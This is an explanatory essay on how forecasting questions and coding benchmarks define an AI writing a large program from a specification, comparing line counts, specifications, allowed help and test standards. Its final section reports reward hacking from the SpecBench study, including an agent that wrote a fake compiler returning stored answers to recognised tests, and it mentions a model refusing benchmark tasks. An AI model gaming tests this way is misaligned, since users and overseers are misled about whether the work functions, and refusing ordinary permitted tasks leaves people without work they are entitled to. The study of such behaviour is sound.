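A program can reach 2,000 lines without being complicated. A Manifold user, Logan Zoellner, tried to prevent this by listing what the program had to contain. His first attempt was Manifold's *One Year from now, will GPT-5 (or another AI model) be able* (2023), which opened in November 2023 and stood at 25% in September 2024. In December 2024 he opened a second market with a new deadline, *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able*. The required features are the same in both:

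- at least 2,000 lines of code
- more than one user interface
- a database with several types of object, which the program stores, retrieves and changes
- several threads, meaning parts that run at the same time
- behaviour that depends in a significant way on what is in the database
- the combined output of several cutting-edge AI models
- at least one model less than 30 days old

The last item, which requires the AI to use a model less than 30 days old, keeps it from simply reproducing a program from its training data. As Zoellner explains in the criteria, no code for running such a model existed a month earlier. The drawback is that a Yes also depends on when models are released, not only on the ability in question. A program that met every other condition would fail if its newest component was six weeks old.

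Zoellner's requirements are also in some tension with Marcus's bracket. Zoellner requires a program that sends a request to a language model, passes the answer to an image model and displays the picture, and lets the design document recommend libraries by name. Such a program is largely glue between things that other people built, so Marcus might well refuse to count it, however long it was.

The AI receives a design document in plain English, writes the whole program without human help, and has to meet every requirement in the document. It may browse the web and run code. It may also try any number of times, as long as it identifies the successful version itself. Zoellner counted an AI as "widely available" if he could use it through a free trial, or through a subscription or payment per use of less than about $50. As of 28 December 2024, OpenAI's o1 qualified and the more expensive o1-pro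 did not.

Zoellner changed the market repeatedly. His example of a sophisticated program was a game similar to *Genshin Impact*, a large commercial title, with all its art generated by AI. A trader named LiamZ replied that nobody could write such a game in 2,000 lines, and asked what the criteria would be. Zoellner pointed to the list of features. He kept the right to add implied requirements, such as a usable interface, and promised to be "extremely generous in the AI's favor" if the result was close. LiamZ, who had bet on No, then sold some of his shares, although the exchange could have taught him only about how Zoellner would judge the market and nothing about AI.

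LiamZ also asked what had happened with the earlier market. After reviewing his most recent project of this kind, Zoellner decided that the original limit of 500 words was too short for a design document and wrote that he would raise it to "3000 words/500 lines". This made the criteria less clear, because Manifold adds automatic summaries of an author's comments to them. One summary now gives the minimum program length as 500 lines, but in the title and the list of features it is still 2,000. Another summary refers to a prompt of *more* than 3,000 words, while the rules allow no more than 3,000. If someone had submitted a good program of 900 lines, traders on both sides could have cited the page to support their position.

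A remark Zoellner made in 2025 suggests that he still had 2,000 lines in mind. He reported that the best model he had tried, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, consistently wrote about 250 lines before it began to make syntax errors and ignore instructions. He put it about three doublings away from a Yes, which would be 2,000 lines. He recalled that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had managed about 50. The increase from 50 to 250 was a little over two doublings in about two years. At that rate, models would reach 2,000 lines around the beginning of 2028, well after the deadline.

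Those figures are impressions, and another trader, qumeric, had a different one. He thought he had produced projects of around 1,000 lines from one prompt, using an agent in the programming tool Cursor and OpenAI's Deep Research, though he had never tried for 2,000. Both men used such tools regularly, yet they disagreed by a factor of four about what AI could already do. This may be partly because Zoellner was describing code written in response to a single prompt, whereas an agent, which the rules also allowed, can work in many steps and check its own work.

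The remaining changes closed loopholes. In April 2025 a trader asked whether someone could refine a prompt over many attempts and then submit only the final version in a fresh window, where it would work the first time. Zoellner ruled this out because the person would have secretly done part of the work. In July another trader, EggSyntax, objected that no judge could see such attempts. Zoellner answered that he would rely on his judgement as someone who works with language models daily, and that he doubted it would be a problem with so little at stake. EggSyntax also asked why the program had to depend on several AI models when most coding agents use one. Zoellner explained that the finished program had to call several models, but he expected a single model to write the code.

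The price was 57% when four people had traded, 53% in April 2025 and 12% on 6 December 2025, with 26 traders and less than a month to go. A search did not find how Zoellner resolved the market. The fall to 12% is weak evidence about how long a program AI could write at the end of 2025. A Yes also required somebody to write a design document, include a model from the past month, and get the judge to accept the result, and Zoellner had promised only to make his best effort to run the test himself. Traders who thought AI could write the program could still have bet on No because they doubted that anyone would run the test.

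### The annulled question on 50,000 lines

The Metaculus question that set the highest number of lines opened on 13 June 2023. LordNPython asked when "a free and public AI" would be able to write working programs of 50,000 or more lines. The question was due to stay open until 2050, but Metaculus annulled it on 25 June 2024. The median date of its 38 forecasters was then 28 July 2026.

A search found no explanation of which clause was at fault, but several terms in the title could be the problem. "Free" could describe a chatbot with a daily limit on unpaid use, or a model that anyone may download but that needs expensive hardware to run. "Public" could mean that anybody can use the model or inspect it. "Working" could mean that the program starts, or that it does everything it should. A question with no deadline before 2050 also has to remain usable through many changes in how companies sell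 AI. Zoellner's $50 limit is arbitrary, but it would have been easy to apply.

The median date has passed, and nobody can say whether the forecast was good. The toolkit that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt is about a third of the required size, and the model was not free. Even a larger program could not settle the matter until it was clear what the 50,000 lines must consist of and what they must be written from.

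### The clauses side by side

The table sets out the questions by clause. A dash marks a point that the question's title leaves open.

| Question | Size in lines | Specification | Help allowed | Correctness | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022 | More than 10,000 | Natural language, or conversation with a user | Answers from a non-expert | Bug-free, reliably | Gluing libraries together |
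| Metaculus, before 2030 | More than 10,000 | — | — | Bug-free, reliably | — |
| Manifold, end of 2029 | At least 10,000 | Natural language | Follow-up questions, tests, several submissions | No more bugs than a human's version | Heavier use of libraries than is normal for people |
| Marcus and Brundage, end of 2027 | More than 10,000 | As in 2022 | As in 2022, with about ten person-weeks of effort per task | Bug-free, reliably, as the judges see it | Gluing libraries together; a system made for one task |
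| Manifold, November 2024 | At least 2,000 | Up to 500 words | None, but the AI may retry if it picks the result | Runs and meets the design document | A person choosing the best attempt |
| Manifold, end of 2025 | At least 2,000 (500 in one amendment) | Up to 3,000 words | As in the 2023 version | As in the 2023 version, with a usable interface | Also prompts refined over many attempts, and models that cost the author $50 or more |
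| LordNPython, no fixed date | 50,000 or more | — | — | "Working" | AI that is not free and public |

The question writers found the number of lines the easiest clause to write, and apart from Zoellner's slip they never had to revisit it. Nearly all their amendments concern the other columns. They had to say how long the specification could be, whether the AI could ask questions, whether a person could retry a prompt, how good a human programmer the AI had to match, and whether several systems could share the work. A forecaster who compared these questions only by number of lines would have missed most of what makes one harder than another.

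Other people prompted many of the changes. LiamZ, EggSyntax and Litt each imagined a particular case, such as a game too large for its line limit or a prompt perfected in private, that exposed a gap the author had missed. This is a good reason to let critics examine a question before anyone bets on it. Once trading has begun, each clarification also changes the value of existing bets. A trader who bought Yes in the 2,000-line market because AI might succeed after many attempts learned only afterwards how narrowly the author interpreted "attempts".

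Even the number of lines can refer to different things. In Manifold's *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line*, the 10,000 lines are the code that the AI receives. Refactoring means reorganising existing code, usually to make it easier to read or faster to run, without changing what it does. The AI starts with a complete program that somebody else designed, so a Yes would not meet the threshold's third clause. Yet a list of forecasts sorted by size would place this question right next to Marcus's.

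## What the model is given and what help is allowed

How hard it is to write a 10,000-line program depends on what the model is given at the start and what help people give it along the way. Specifications differ in how much they leave the model to decide and in whether they mainly describe what users will see or how the code is built.

### From a wish to a running program

A one-line request such as "Write me a calendar program" specifies almost nothing, so the person making it relies on the programmer to fill in the rest sensibly. Topos Institute's *Trustworthy Reification* (2023) similarly argues that recipes and prompts are practical only because people trust the cook or the engineer.

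Models can be good at filling gaps in a request. On his website Essence of Software, the MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson describes an experiment from the time of GPT-4. He asked for code that lets users of a social network read their friends' posts. The model's code also let users read their own posts, which he hadn't requested but obviously wanted.

A design document describes the program's features, data and main rules, usually over a few pages. Zoellner wanted the one in *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able* to be an English description with some technical details. He ruled out "obvious code golf", presumably meaning squeezing code into the prompt.

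Some design documents include *class diagrams*, which list the program's classes and functions, what each takes in and returns, and how they connect. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives models such diagrams because programmers in companies often work from a finished design. For each of its 61 Python projects, which average about 1,200 lines, the model receives a description in ordinary language, a diagram of the packages (groups of files) and a class diagram. Li and colleagues extracted the diagrams from the existing code with an analysis tool, and programmers then checked them. A model that follows a design document with class diagrams does not meet the threshold's third clause.

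A behavioural contract instead fixes what the program does for every input and leaves its internal design open. *Specification-driven design*, a talk hosted by the Chaos Computer Club, recommends such specifications, along with tests that check whether an implementation follows them. CommonMark, for example, defines exactly how to convert Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, into a web page. Epoch AI used it for one of the tasks in MirrorCode.

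Finally, the specification can be a running program that the model may query, as in ProgramBench and MirrorCode. ProgramBench's instructions, reprinted in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), call the program and its bundled documentation "the only source of truth". The model then has to recover the specification from the behaviour it observes, as *ProgramBench* (2026) points out.

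The table shows what three of these kinds would leave undecided for a calendar program. The design document in the middle column is a hypothetical page that lists the accepted inputs, makes Sunday the first day of the week and mentions the days missing from September 1752.

| Decision | One-line wish | Design document | Running program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users may type | Open | Settled | Settled, if the model tries enough inputs |
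| Which day starts the week | Open | Settled | Settled, and visible in any month |
| When the Gregorian calendar begins | Open | Settled | Settled, but easy to miss |
| Headings and spacing | Open | Open | Settled to the character |
| What happens if a user asks for month 13 | Open | Open | Settled, if the model tries it |
| How to calculate the weekday of a date | Open | Open | Open |
| Which functions and files to write | Open | Open | Open |

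A model given only the wish could reasonably start the Gregorian calendar in 1752 for a British user and in 1918 for a Russian one. A running program uses only one date, but a model won't find it if it never checks the program's output for 1752. This is one reason Epoch AI supplies example tests as well as documentation. A longer specification doesn't always settle more of what users see. For example, a class diagram would settle the last row of the table but could leave the headings and spacing open.

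### Rules written for people

Often the only description of what a program should do was written for human readers. Anthony asked Metaculus forecasters about such a case in *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?*. The question's tags include the card games *Magic: The Gathering* and *Hearthstone* and the company DeepMind. They probably refer to early research like the work Kotaku described in *Google DeepMind Is Now Analysing Magic And Hearthstone Cards*, where DeepMind and Oxford University tried to turn the data on such cards into code.

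A card game's rulebook falls somewhere between a design document and a behavioural contract. It defines the legal moves fairly precisely, but players still fill in a good deal themselves. If a card reads "Draw a card when a creature dies" and two creatures die at once, the players can agree whether to draw one card or two, but a programmer has to decide in advance. The rulebook also doesn't specify what appears on the screen or how to save a game.

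Recorded games can fill some of the gaps. Stanford HAI's talk *Code World Models for General Game Playing* presents a method in which a language model receives a description of a game and examples of play, then writes a program that models the game. If two creatures died at once in one of the examples, that example could show how many cards the player drew.

The 108 forecasters on Anthony's question gave a probability of 63%. The question is closed to forecasts but has not yet been resolved. "Reliable" is as hard to judge here as it was in Marcus's task, and someone may also have to decide whether a program interprets a rule as intended. In an experiment by METR (2026), a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write simple text-only versions of two existing card games, played each for about two hours, and found them mostly playable but very rough. This is encouraging for a Yes, but two games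 are too few to establish reliability. Both games also have detailed wikis and appear often on the internet, so the model may have known far more about them than it could learn from a new game's rulebook.

### How much of the work the specification contains

Someone who describes a program in enough detail for a model to build it may already have done much of the work. Gabriella Gonzalez argues this in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on her programming blog, Haskell for all. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published a specification with Symphony and invited readers to have an agent use it to rebuild the program in any programming language.

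The specification is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. It lists the database fields and gives a formula for the delay before retrying a failed job, which starts at 10 seconds and doubles after each failure, up to five minutes. It even includes *pseudocode*, instructions laid out like a program but in no particular programming language. Gonzalez thinks that writing a specification this precise amounts to programming.

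She then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in the language Haskell. The result had several bugs, which she had to prompt the agent to fix. Even when the program ran without errors, it made no progress on a test job that asked only for an empty repository. Gonzalez takes this as further evidence against generating code from specifications, but it also weakens her first point. If the document had contained nearly all the work, an agent should have found the rest easy. She also notes that most implementations of YAML, a common data format, don't fully follow its specification, although it is extremely detailed and comes with tests. Evidently, a detailed specification can still leave a lot of work to do.

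Some of this work is routine. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* mentions code for storing results, connecting to other systems and keeping logs, which a specification of the main logic can leave out. With a behavioural contract, the model also has to find the algorithms. A contract for a calendar implies that 1 March 1900 was a Thursday, but it needn't include a method for working that out. The model must then divide the program into parts and make them work together, which is why Epoch AI distinguishes rebuilding a program from translating its code piece by piece.

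RealBench gives some evidence of how much a design helps. Li and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, which had one attempt per project and could not run their code. When the models worked file by file from both diagrams, their programs passed an average of 16% of the tests, compared with about 4% without the class diagram.

Li and colleagues conclude that a detailed design is very important for generating whole projects. However, their tests call functions and classes by names that often appear only in the class diagram. A model without the diagram could have written good code under other names and still failed, so part of the drop in scores without it has nothing to do with design. Even with the full design, these models failed about five tests in six. Most of their difficulty was in writing the code, though current agents, which can run and correct their work, would probably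 do much better.

Project size did not predict difficulty well in these tests. With both diagrams, the file-by-file scores averaged 22% for projects under 500 lines, 6% for those between 500 and 1,000, 24% for those between 1,000 and 2,000, and 13% for anything larger.

Gonzalez's argument is strongest against specifications that describe a program's internals, as Symphony's does. It is much weaker against a contract or a running program, where the model still has to work out how to produce the behaviour. A forecasting question can account for this difference by limiting the specification's length and excluding pseudocode and lists of internal functions.

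### Rebuilding a program and designing a new one

Even if a model did all the coding, critics can also object that rebuilding an existing program is easier than designing a new one. The original designers had to decide what would be useful, and the model can look up their decisions. The model can also check its progress because the task is so precise, and Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode, said on an Epoch AI podcast that this is partly why models can keep working for so long.

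Jackson asked GPT-4 for a program to draw his family tree and ran into a design problem. The program was about 100 lines long and had no bugs as far as he could tell, but the tree it drew had so many crossing lines that nobody could read it. He then asked for code to put each generation on its own level, but that didn't solve the problem. His request hadn't said what makes a tree readable, and he recognised the failure only when he saw the drawing.

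Most software may be more like the family tree than like a calendar with a published standard. Panchekha, a computer scientist who works on specifications for web page layout, argues that a program with one end-to-end specification is an unusual special case, and that most programs have many specifications at different levels.

One reply is that exact reproduction is harder than design in some respects. The original programmer could choose whichever layout was easiest to code, while the model has to match that layout and every bug in it. If the specification is a running program, the model must also plan experiments to discover what the program does. The threshold also starts from a specification, so it doesn't require the model to decide what users need.

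The reply justifies using existing programs to test the threshold, but not broader conclusions about software work. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, doesn't draw those conclusions. He takes success on MirrorCode to mean that AI can develop similar software, up to some level of complexity, if it has a precise specification or set of tests. Somebody who wants to know whether AI could replace a software team should also try giving it short design documents, and accept that people will have to judge the results.

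### What people may do along the way

The second clause of the threshold forbids people from writing or repairing code, but they can still contribute a lot to a program without doing either.

An agent may ask questions if the answers concern only what the program should do. For example, a customer can say whether weeks should start on Monday without knowing how to program. If the agent asks why all its dates are one column too far left, the person who answers is debugging, and the AI has no longer written the program end to end.

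Error messages from a computer don't count as human help. MirrorCode, for instance, includes a tool that runs the agent's code against the visible tests and reports the results without ending the attempt. Bug reports from a person do count, because finding a bug can be harder than fixing it. Gonzalez's version of Symphony was not an end-to-end success because, although she wrote none of the fixes, she noticed that it needed them.

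The remark "you have forgotten 1752" is a bug report if the specification mentions 1752, and a late addition to the specification if it doesn't. In the second case, the fair procedure is to add the requirement to the specification and let the agent start again unattended.

A person who has seen a bug can also help the model by rewording the request, without mentioning the bug. In an earlier version of his experiment, Jackson described the friends in abstract terms and asked for a method that "connects a node n1 to a node n2". The resulting code made friendship one-sided, so one user could read the other's posts but not the reverse. He reports that asking for a method that connects "one node to another" produced the correct program. The new wording looks like an ordinary specification, but Jackson knew to make the change because he had seen the fault.

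If a person repairs the code, the synthesis is no longer end-to-end, even if the repair is small. One wrong character can keep a 10,000-line program from starting, and finding the error can take longer than writing a new function.

A person who picks the best of several attempts can greatly raise a model's success rate without changing any code. Suppose a model produces a working program once in 20 attempts. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If each program has 10,000 lines, the person may have to review half a million lines to find one that works. If the model must choose instead and picks at random, its chance of success is still only 5%. It can improve on this by testing its programs against the specification and discarding those that fail.

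When the model must pick its own best attempt, the score measures what a user would receive. Without that rule, the score reflects the best attempt that an expert with plenty of time could find.

Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) counts only the first try. That works for a model that writes its answer in one go, but an agent may rewrite its program dozens of times before submitting it. A better rule for agents is to count the first program the agent declares finished. Epoch AI runs each MirrorCode task three times and reports the average success rate, so that one lucky run is not mistaken for reliable success.

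Finally, people build the agent's tools and decide how it works, and these choices can greatly affect the results. On RealBench's largest projects, the model DeepSeek-V3 passed 2% of the tests when it wrote everything at once and 15% when it wrote one file at a time. Li and colleagues used the same two procedures for every project, so a program written with this kind of help still counts as end-to-end. It would not count if the agent used a tool that somebody built for that particular task, such as a weekday calculator for the calendar program, because the tool would be part of the program.

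### Money and time

A model that fails on a small budget can succeed on a larger one, so the definition needs to state a spending limit. According to Epoch AI, many software benchmarks allow only about $1 to $10 of computing per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. If Claude Opus 4.7 spent its $251 evenly over the 14 hours it worked on the bioinformatics toolkit, a $10 limit would have stopped it after about 33 minutes, and its failure to finish would have looked like a lack of ability.

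Time needs a limit separate from the token limit. One of the largest MirrorCode tasks took an agent 19 days and $2,600 in a single run, without human intervention. The benchmark's current leaderboard allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt but only 7 days, so that run would have been cut off 12 days early. Before the benchmark's release, Adamczewski said that the best models could not finish the hardest tasks with up to about a billion tokens. His best guess was that they could manage programs of around 100,000 lines with more tokens, though he was very uncertain.

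Spending also needs an upper limit, because somebody with unlimited money could keep generating programs until one happened to work. The limit should include failed attempts. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries at $251 each costs about $5,000 per working program, not counting the cost of finding the one that works.

The same accounting should include the hours people spend preparing the task. If an engineer takes six weeks to write a specification and an agent then builds the program in a day, a forecast that counts only the agent's day will overstate the firm's savings.

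## When a generated program counts as working

Marcus's programming task requires more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug, which hardly any programmer could promise. Suppose a careful programmer leaves one defect per 1,000 lines on average. If each line has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that a 10,000-line program has no defects is

> 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

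or about 0.005%. Only one such program in 22,000 would be clean. To have an even chance of writing a clean one, the programmer could leave only one defect in about 14,400 lines. Real defects tend to cluster, so clean programs are more common than this, but the average program would still contain ten defects.

The same arithmetic applies to larger parts. If a program has 50 parts and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, all 50 will be right in about 61% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰). Halving the error rate would raise this to 78%. If the model instead finds and fixes nine in ten faulty parts, each part is right 99.9% of the time and the whole program 95% of the time. For a large program, a model's ability to find and fix its own mistakes can therefore matter more than a moderate improvement in its first drafts.

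### What can replace "bug-free"

The usual substitute is to require the program to pass every hidden test. This is strict, but a program that passes can still have bugs. If a program passes 770 tests drawn at random from the ways people will use it, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails in less than about 0.4% of uses. If it passes 38 such tests, the limit is 7.6%. These figures are a rough guide because testers deliberately choose tests that cover many features, including rare ones.

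A looser standard accepts any program that passes 95% of the tests. With 770 tests, that allows 38 failures, and the percentage doesn't show how serious they are. One version of `cal` might get every date before 1753 wrong, while another might crash whenever the user runs it without typing any numbers. Both could pass 95% of the tests, but most people would never notice the errors in old dates and would immediately give up on the version that crashes.

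A person could instead judge whether the program meets its user's needs. The Manifold market that allows an AI's program as many bugs as a human programmer's version uses a similar standard. Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit, shows why somebody might prefer to judge this way. According to Epoch AI, the one test it failed concerned a rarely used command for changing date annotations. A biologist who never uses that command would say the program works, but another might need it every day, so the judge has to know who the user is.

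These standards all apply to a single program, but Marcus also wanted AI to succeed *reliably*. Testing reliability requires repeated runs on many specifications and a rule for how many may fail. A model that produces one perfect program in five attempts has shown it can do the task, but any single attempt will probably fail.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released ProgramBench in May 2026. The model receives a compiled program that it can run but not read, the program's documentation, and any files the model could not sensibly make for itself, such as images. Without internet access, it must write new source code, in any programming language, and a script that builds the program. The 200 programs range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635, and include the media tool FFmpeg and the interpreter for the programming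 language PHP.

An AI agent wrote most of the tests by running each original program on varied inputs and recording the program's behavior. The agent had access to the source code, so it could check which lines the tests ran and write more tests for the rest. The developers then discarded any test that the original program did not pass consistently, and any that a dummy program passed. The median task has 770 tests, and the model being tested has no access to them while it works.

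Even these suites leave some of the original code untested. They exercise 82% of the code for jq, a tool that searches and rearranges data, and 62% for PHP. *ProgramBench* reports that this coverage is broadly comparable to that of the tests the projects' own developers wrote. A model could pass every PHP test without reproducing what the other 38% of the code does.

Each attempt could take up to six hours and 1,000 steps. None of the nine models in the original experiment passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on the looser measure, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. It averaged 93 steps and $3.81 per program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 steps and $27.09 but reached the 95% mark on only 1.6% of programs, while GPT-5.4 averaged 16 steps and reached it on none. Most attempts therefore ended long before the step limit, presumably because the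 models treated their programs as finished.

The first full solution came within a week. On 12 May, Kilian Lieret, one of ProgramBench's developers, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at two reasoning-effort settings, once in C and once in Python. He added in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (2026) that the model at its highest setting did significantly better than Opus 4.7 on every measure.

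Later scores are harder to interpret. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page of test results for a model released in September, includes a score of 7%, third among 66 models. The score appears to come from ProgramBench, since its margin of error fits a benchmark of 200 tasks. If it counts only full solutions, it represents 14 programs. Some or all of the score may reflect other models' work, because Vals AI used Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as substitutes when Fable 5.1 refused a task. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows that the earlier Fable 5 had handed every ProgramBench task to a substitute.

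MirrorCode also has models rebuild existing programs, but it gives them example tests and a tool for scoring their code against those tests. However, it scores each test more strictly than ProgramBench does. Both normal output and error messages must match the original exactly, whereas a ProgramBench test may check only for certain text or that a file exists. Each MirrorCode program has hundreds to thousands of tests. Some come from the original project or from real data, and others were generated with the help of a language model.

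The benchmark has 25 programs in three size groups. For the launch results, attempts on all but the largest programs had a budget of 1 billion tokens, and Epoch AI set no time limit. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode...* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs such as `uuid`, but none solved any in the largest group. When a model failed, it typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

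The developers, whom Clark quotes, also looked at the best attempt by any model on each program. Seventeen of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that scored over 99%. Gotree must be among those four, because its best versions each failed one test. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt it in several programming languages, at $100 to $400 each. The models did worst on ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did poorly on a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

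The developers also say that Opus 4.7 "reimplemented" pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. They describe gotree as successfully reimplemented too, although no version passed every test, so pkl may also have failed some tests. Anyone who wants to settle a forecasting question with such a result should ask how many tests failed.

The current MirrorCode leaderboard excludes the small programs and has different limits on tokens and time. A model that scores 40% there may be better than Opus 4.7, which scored 56% at launch, because models no longer get credit for small programs such as `uuid`.

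### Building a program from a written specification

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a written specification and an empty folder. The median specification has about 17,000 characters, or roughly 2,800 words at six characters per word, which is just within the limit in Zoellner's 2,000-line market. Each of the 186 specifications is based on an existing project. The projects span 11 programming languages and have a median length of 7,360 lines.

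A software engineer and a language model write the tests for each project together, using only the functions and commands a user would see, so a program with a different internal design can still pass. They then write the specification to cover everything the tests check. If a test depends on a choice the specification leaves open, such as the order of a program's results, they state the choice in the specification or change the test to accept any reasonable one. AI reviewers then look for remaining mismatches between the tests and the specification, partly by examining the tests that models failed.

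The model works without internet access for up to four hours. It must also write an installation script, because the graders copy its code to a fresh system and install it there. This catches programs that ran only because of a temporary file on the model's system. The program must then pass every hidden test, and the median task has 38.

Ding and colleagues ran each of 13 models four times on all the specifications. Average success on a single attempt, or pass@1, ranged from 11.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 67.7% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5 scored 65.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 61.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 improved steadily as the researchers raised its reasoning effort, but the highest setting used many more tokens without solving more tasks.

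An average of 67.7% doesn't show how reliable Opus 5 is on any one program. If every specification were equally hard for it, it would succeed in all four runs on only 0.677⁴, or 21%, of them. If it always solved the same specifications and always failed the rest, it would succeed in all four runs on 67.7%. A customer should expect a failure in about one of every three attempts in the first case, but could rely on the model completely in the second if their program was among those it solved. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if the benchmark's results include how many tasks the model solved in every run.

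Ding and colleagues give no partial credit. They argue that a program missing one critical feature may be unusable, however many other tests it passes. They also point out that the share of tests passed depends on how the tester divides the program's behaviour into tests. If a tester writes 50 tests for leap years and one for reading the user's input, a calendar program that can't read any input could in principle score 98%. But their rule gives a program with one obscure fault the same score as one that doesn't start.

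### Why the scores disagree

Newer models do not account for the differences, although Ding and colleagues published their results five months after ProgramBench's developers did. Some models were run on more than one of these tests, and their scores differ just as much. The table gives the share of tasks that each model fully solved.

| Model | ProgramBench | MirrorCode at launch | E2E-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
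| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | — | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 56% | — |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 32% | — |
| GPT-5.5 | First task solved in May | 44% | 46.1% |

The number of tests is a likely explanation for Opus 4.6's results. Budget doesn't explain them, because the model had more time on ProgramBench than on E2E-SWE and took more steps per program (an average of 260, compared with 220). If a program had an independent 99% chance of passing each test, it would pass all 38 tests of a typical E2E-SWE task 68% of the time, but all 770 tests of a typical ProgramBench task only 0.04% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, because one bug often causes many, and a single E2E-SWE test may check a series of actions. The true difference is therefore much smaller, but having more tests still makes a program less likely to pass them all.

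The two benchmarks also differ in how much of the original program the model has to reproduce. ProgramBench's test writer tried to exercise every line. The E2E-SWE engineers selected important features and could leave out those that were trivial or impossible to test. A model can therefore pass an E2E-SWE task based on a 7,360-line project without rebuilding everything the project does.

E2E-SWE and ProgramBench also differ in whether the model is told what it needs to know. If a test checked how `cal` handles the missing days in September 1752, an E2E-SWE specification would have to mention them, while in ProgramBench the model would have to discover them by running the original program. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 new tasks with the same design, treats this investigation as a substantial part of the work and reports that four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions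 on it.

It is debatable whether a model that never tried September 1752 has failed at programming. ProgramBench argues that the task is fair because a model can see every expected output by running the right command. It also reports a check of all 200 tasks, which found no tests that used options missing from the documentation. Someone hiring a programmer to replace an old system without a manual would want this skill of learning what a program does by running it. For a forecast about turning specifications into programs, though, E2E-SWE is more direct evidence, because a model can fail it only by not doing what the specification states or clearly implies.

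That is true only if the tests match the specification. Ding and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. The audit found that 59.4% had flaws in their tests or descriptions that could cause a correct answer to fail. A large program has many more requirements than the small repairs in SWE-bench Verified, so its tests are more likely to include an unfair one. If 1% of tests were unfair, about 32% of tasks with 38 tests would contain at least one, and even a perfect programmer would fail those tasks.

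To estimate how often this happens in E2E-SWE, Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine every failure in 744 attempts by four models. In 29 attempts, it attributed at least one failed test to a problem with the task. Ignoring those tests would have turned 16 failed attempts into successes, raising the overall success rate by 2.2 percentage points. If Opus 5's judgments are right, flawed tasks explain few of the failures. But Opus 5 was one of the four models, so it was partly judging its own work. The audit also covered only failures, so it could find tests that were too strict but not tests that a bad program could pass.

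Budget and feedback matter more in the comparison between ProgramBench and MirrorCode. Opus 4.7 spent $251 on MirrorCode's gotree program and an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench program. ProgramBench's six-hour limit would have stopped the 14-hour gotree run less than halfway through. But Opus 4.7 didn't come close to using all its steps on ProgramBench, so a higher limit alone would probably have changed little. On MirrorCode, a model can run example tests to find out that its program is still wrong, whereas on ProgramBench it has to write its own tests and can stop too early.

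The choice of programs also contributes, since a few small utilities raise the average in a set of 25. But Opus 4.7 failed only one test when copying gotree, which is nearly twice as long as ProgramBench's median program. It seems likely that the model could reproduce at least one of the 200 ProgramBench programs under the same conditions.

### Programs that pass only the visible tests

Feedback from tests can also mislead, because an agent that works until all the visible tests pass may write a program that does little beyond passing them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The reference solutions have between 1,500 and 110,000 lines. The model gets a specification, visible tests, and some starter code with unfinished functions, so it doesn't choose the program's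 whole structure.

Each visible test checks one feature, and each hidden test combines several. For a calendar program with an option to start the week on Monday, one visible test might print September 1752 and another an ordinary month with the option switched on. A hidden test would print September 1752 with weeks starting on Monday. This test adds no new requirement, because the specification already describes both features and their use together.

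Zhao and colleagues calculate a program's gap by subtracting the share of hidden tests it passes from the share of visible tests it passes. A program that passes all the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. Every model they tried could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. The coding agent Claude Code had an average gap of 43 to 48 points, depending on the procedure for revising its programs. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one.

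The gap was larger for larger programs. Among tasks whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points, while above 25,000 lines it reached 100. A line fitted to the 90th percentile, the gap that nine out of ten attempts stay below, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so the line is a poor guide to the result for a particular program. Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide neatly into separate parts.

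The most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. One agent wrote 2,900 lines that recognised the test programs and returned stored answers. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent exploits the tests instead of doing what the user wants. That term fits the fake compiler, but other gaps may come from genuine attempts that failed. A model that tries to combine the Monday option with September 1752 and makes a mistake gets the same score as one that never tried. This difference doesn't matter for the threshold, because the program fails in either case.

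More rounds of revision did not reliably reduce the gap. In each round, the agent could fix the design, but it could also add a special case to pass one more visible test. For forecasters, a report that an AI-written program "passes all its tests" is therefore much weaker evidence than a score on hidden tests if the model could see the tests or wrote them itself.

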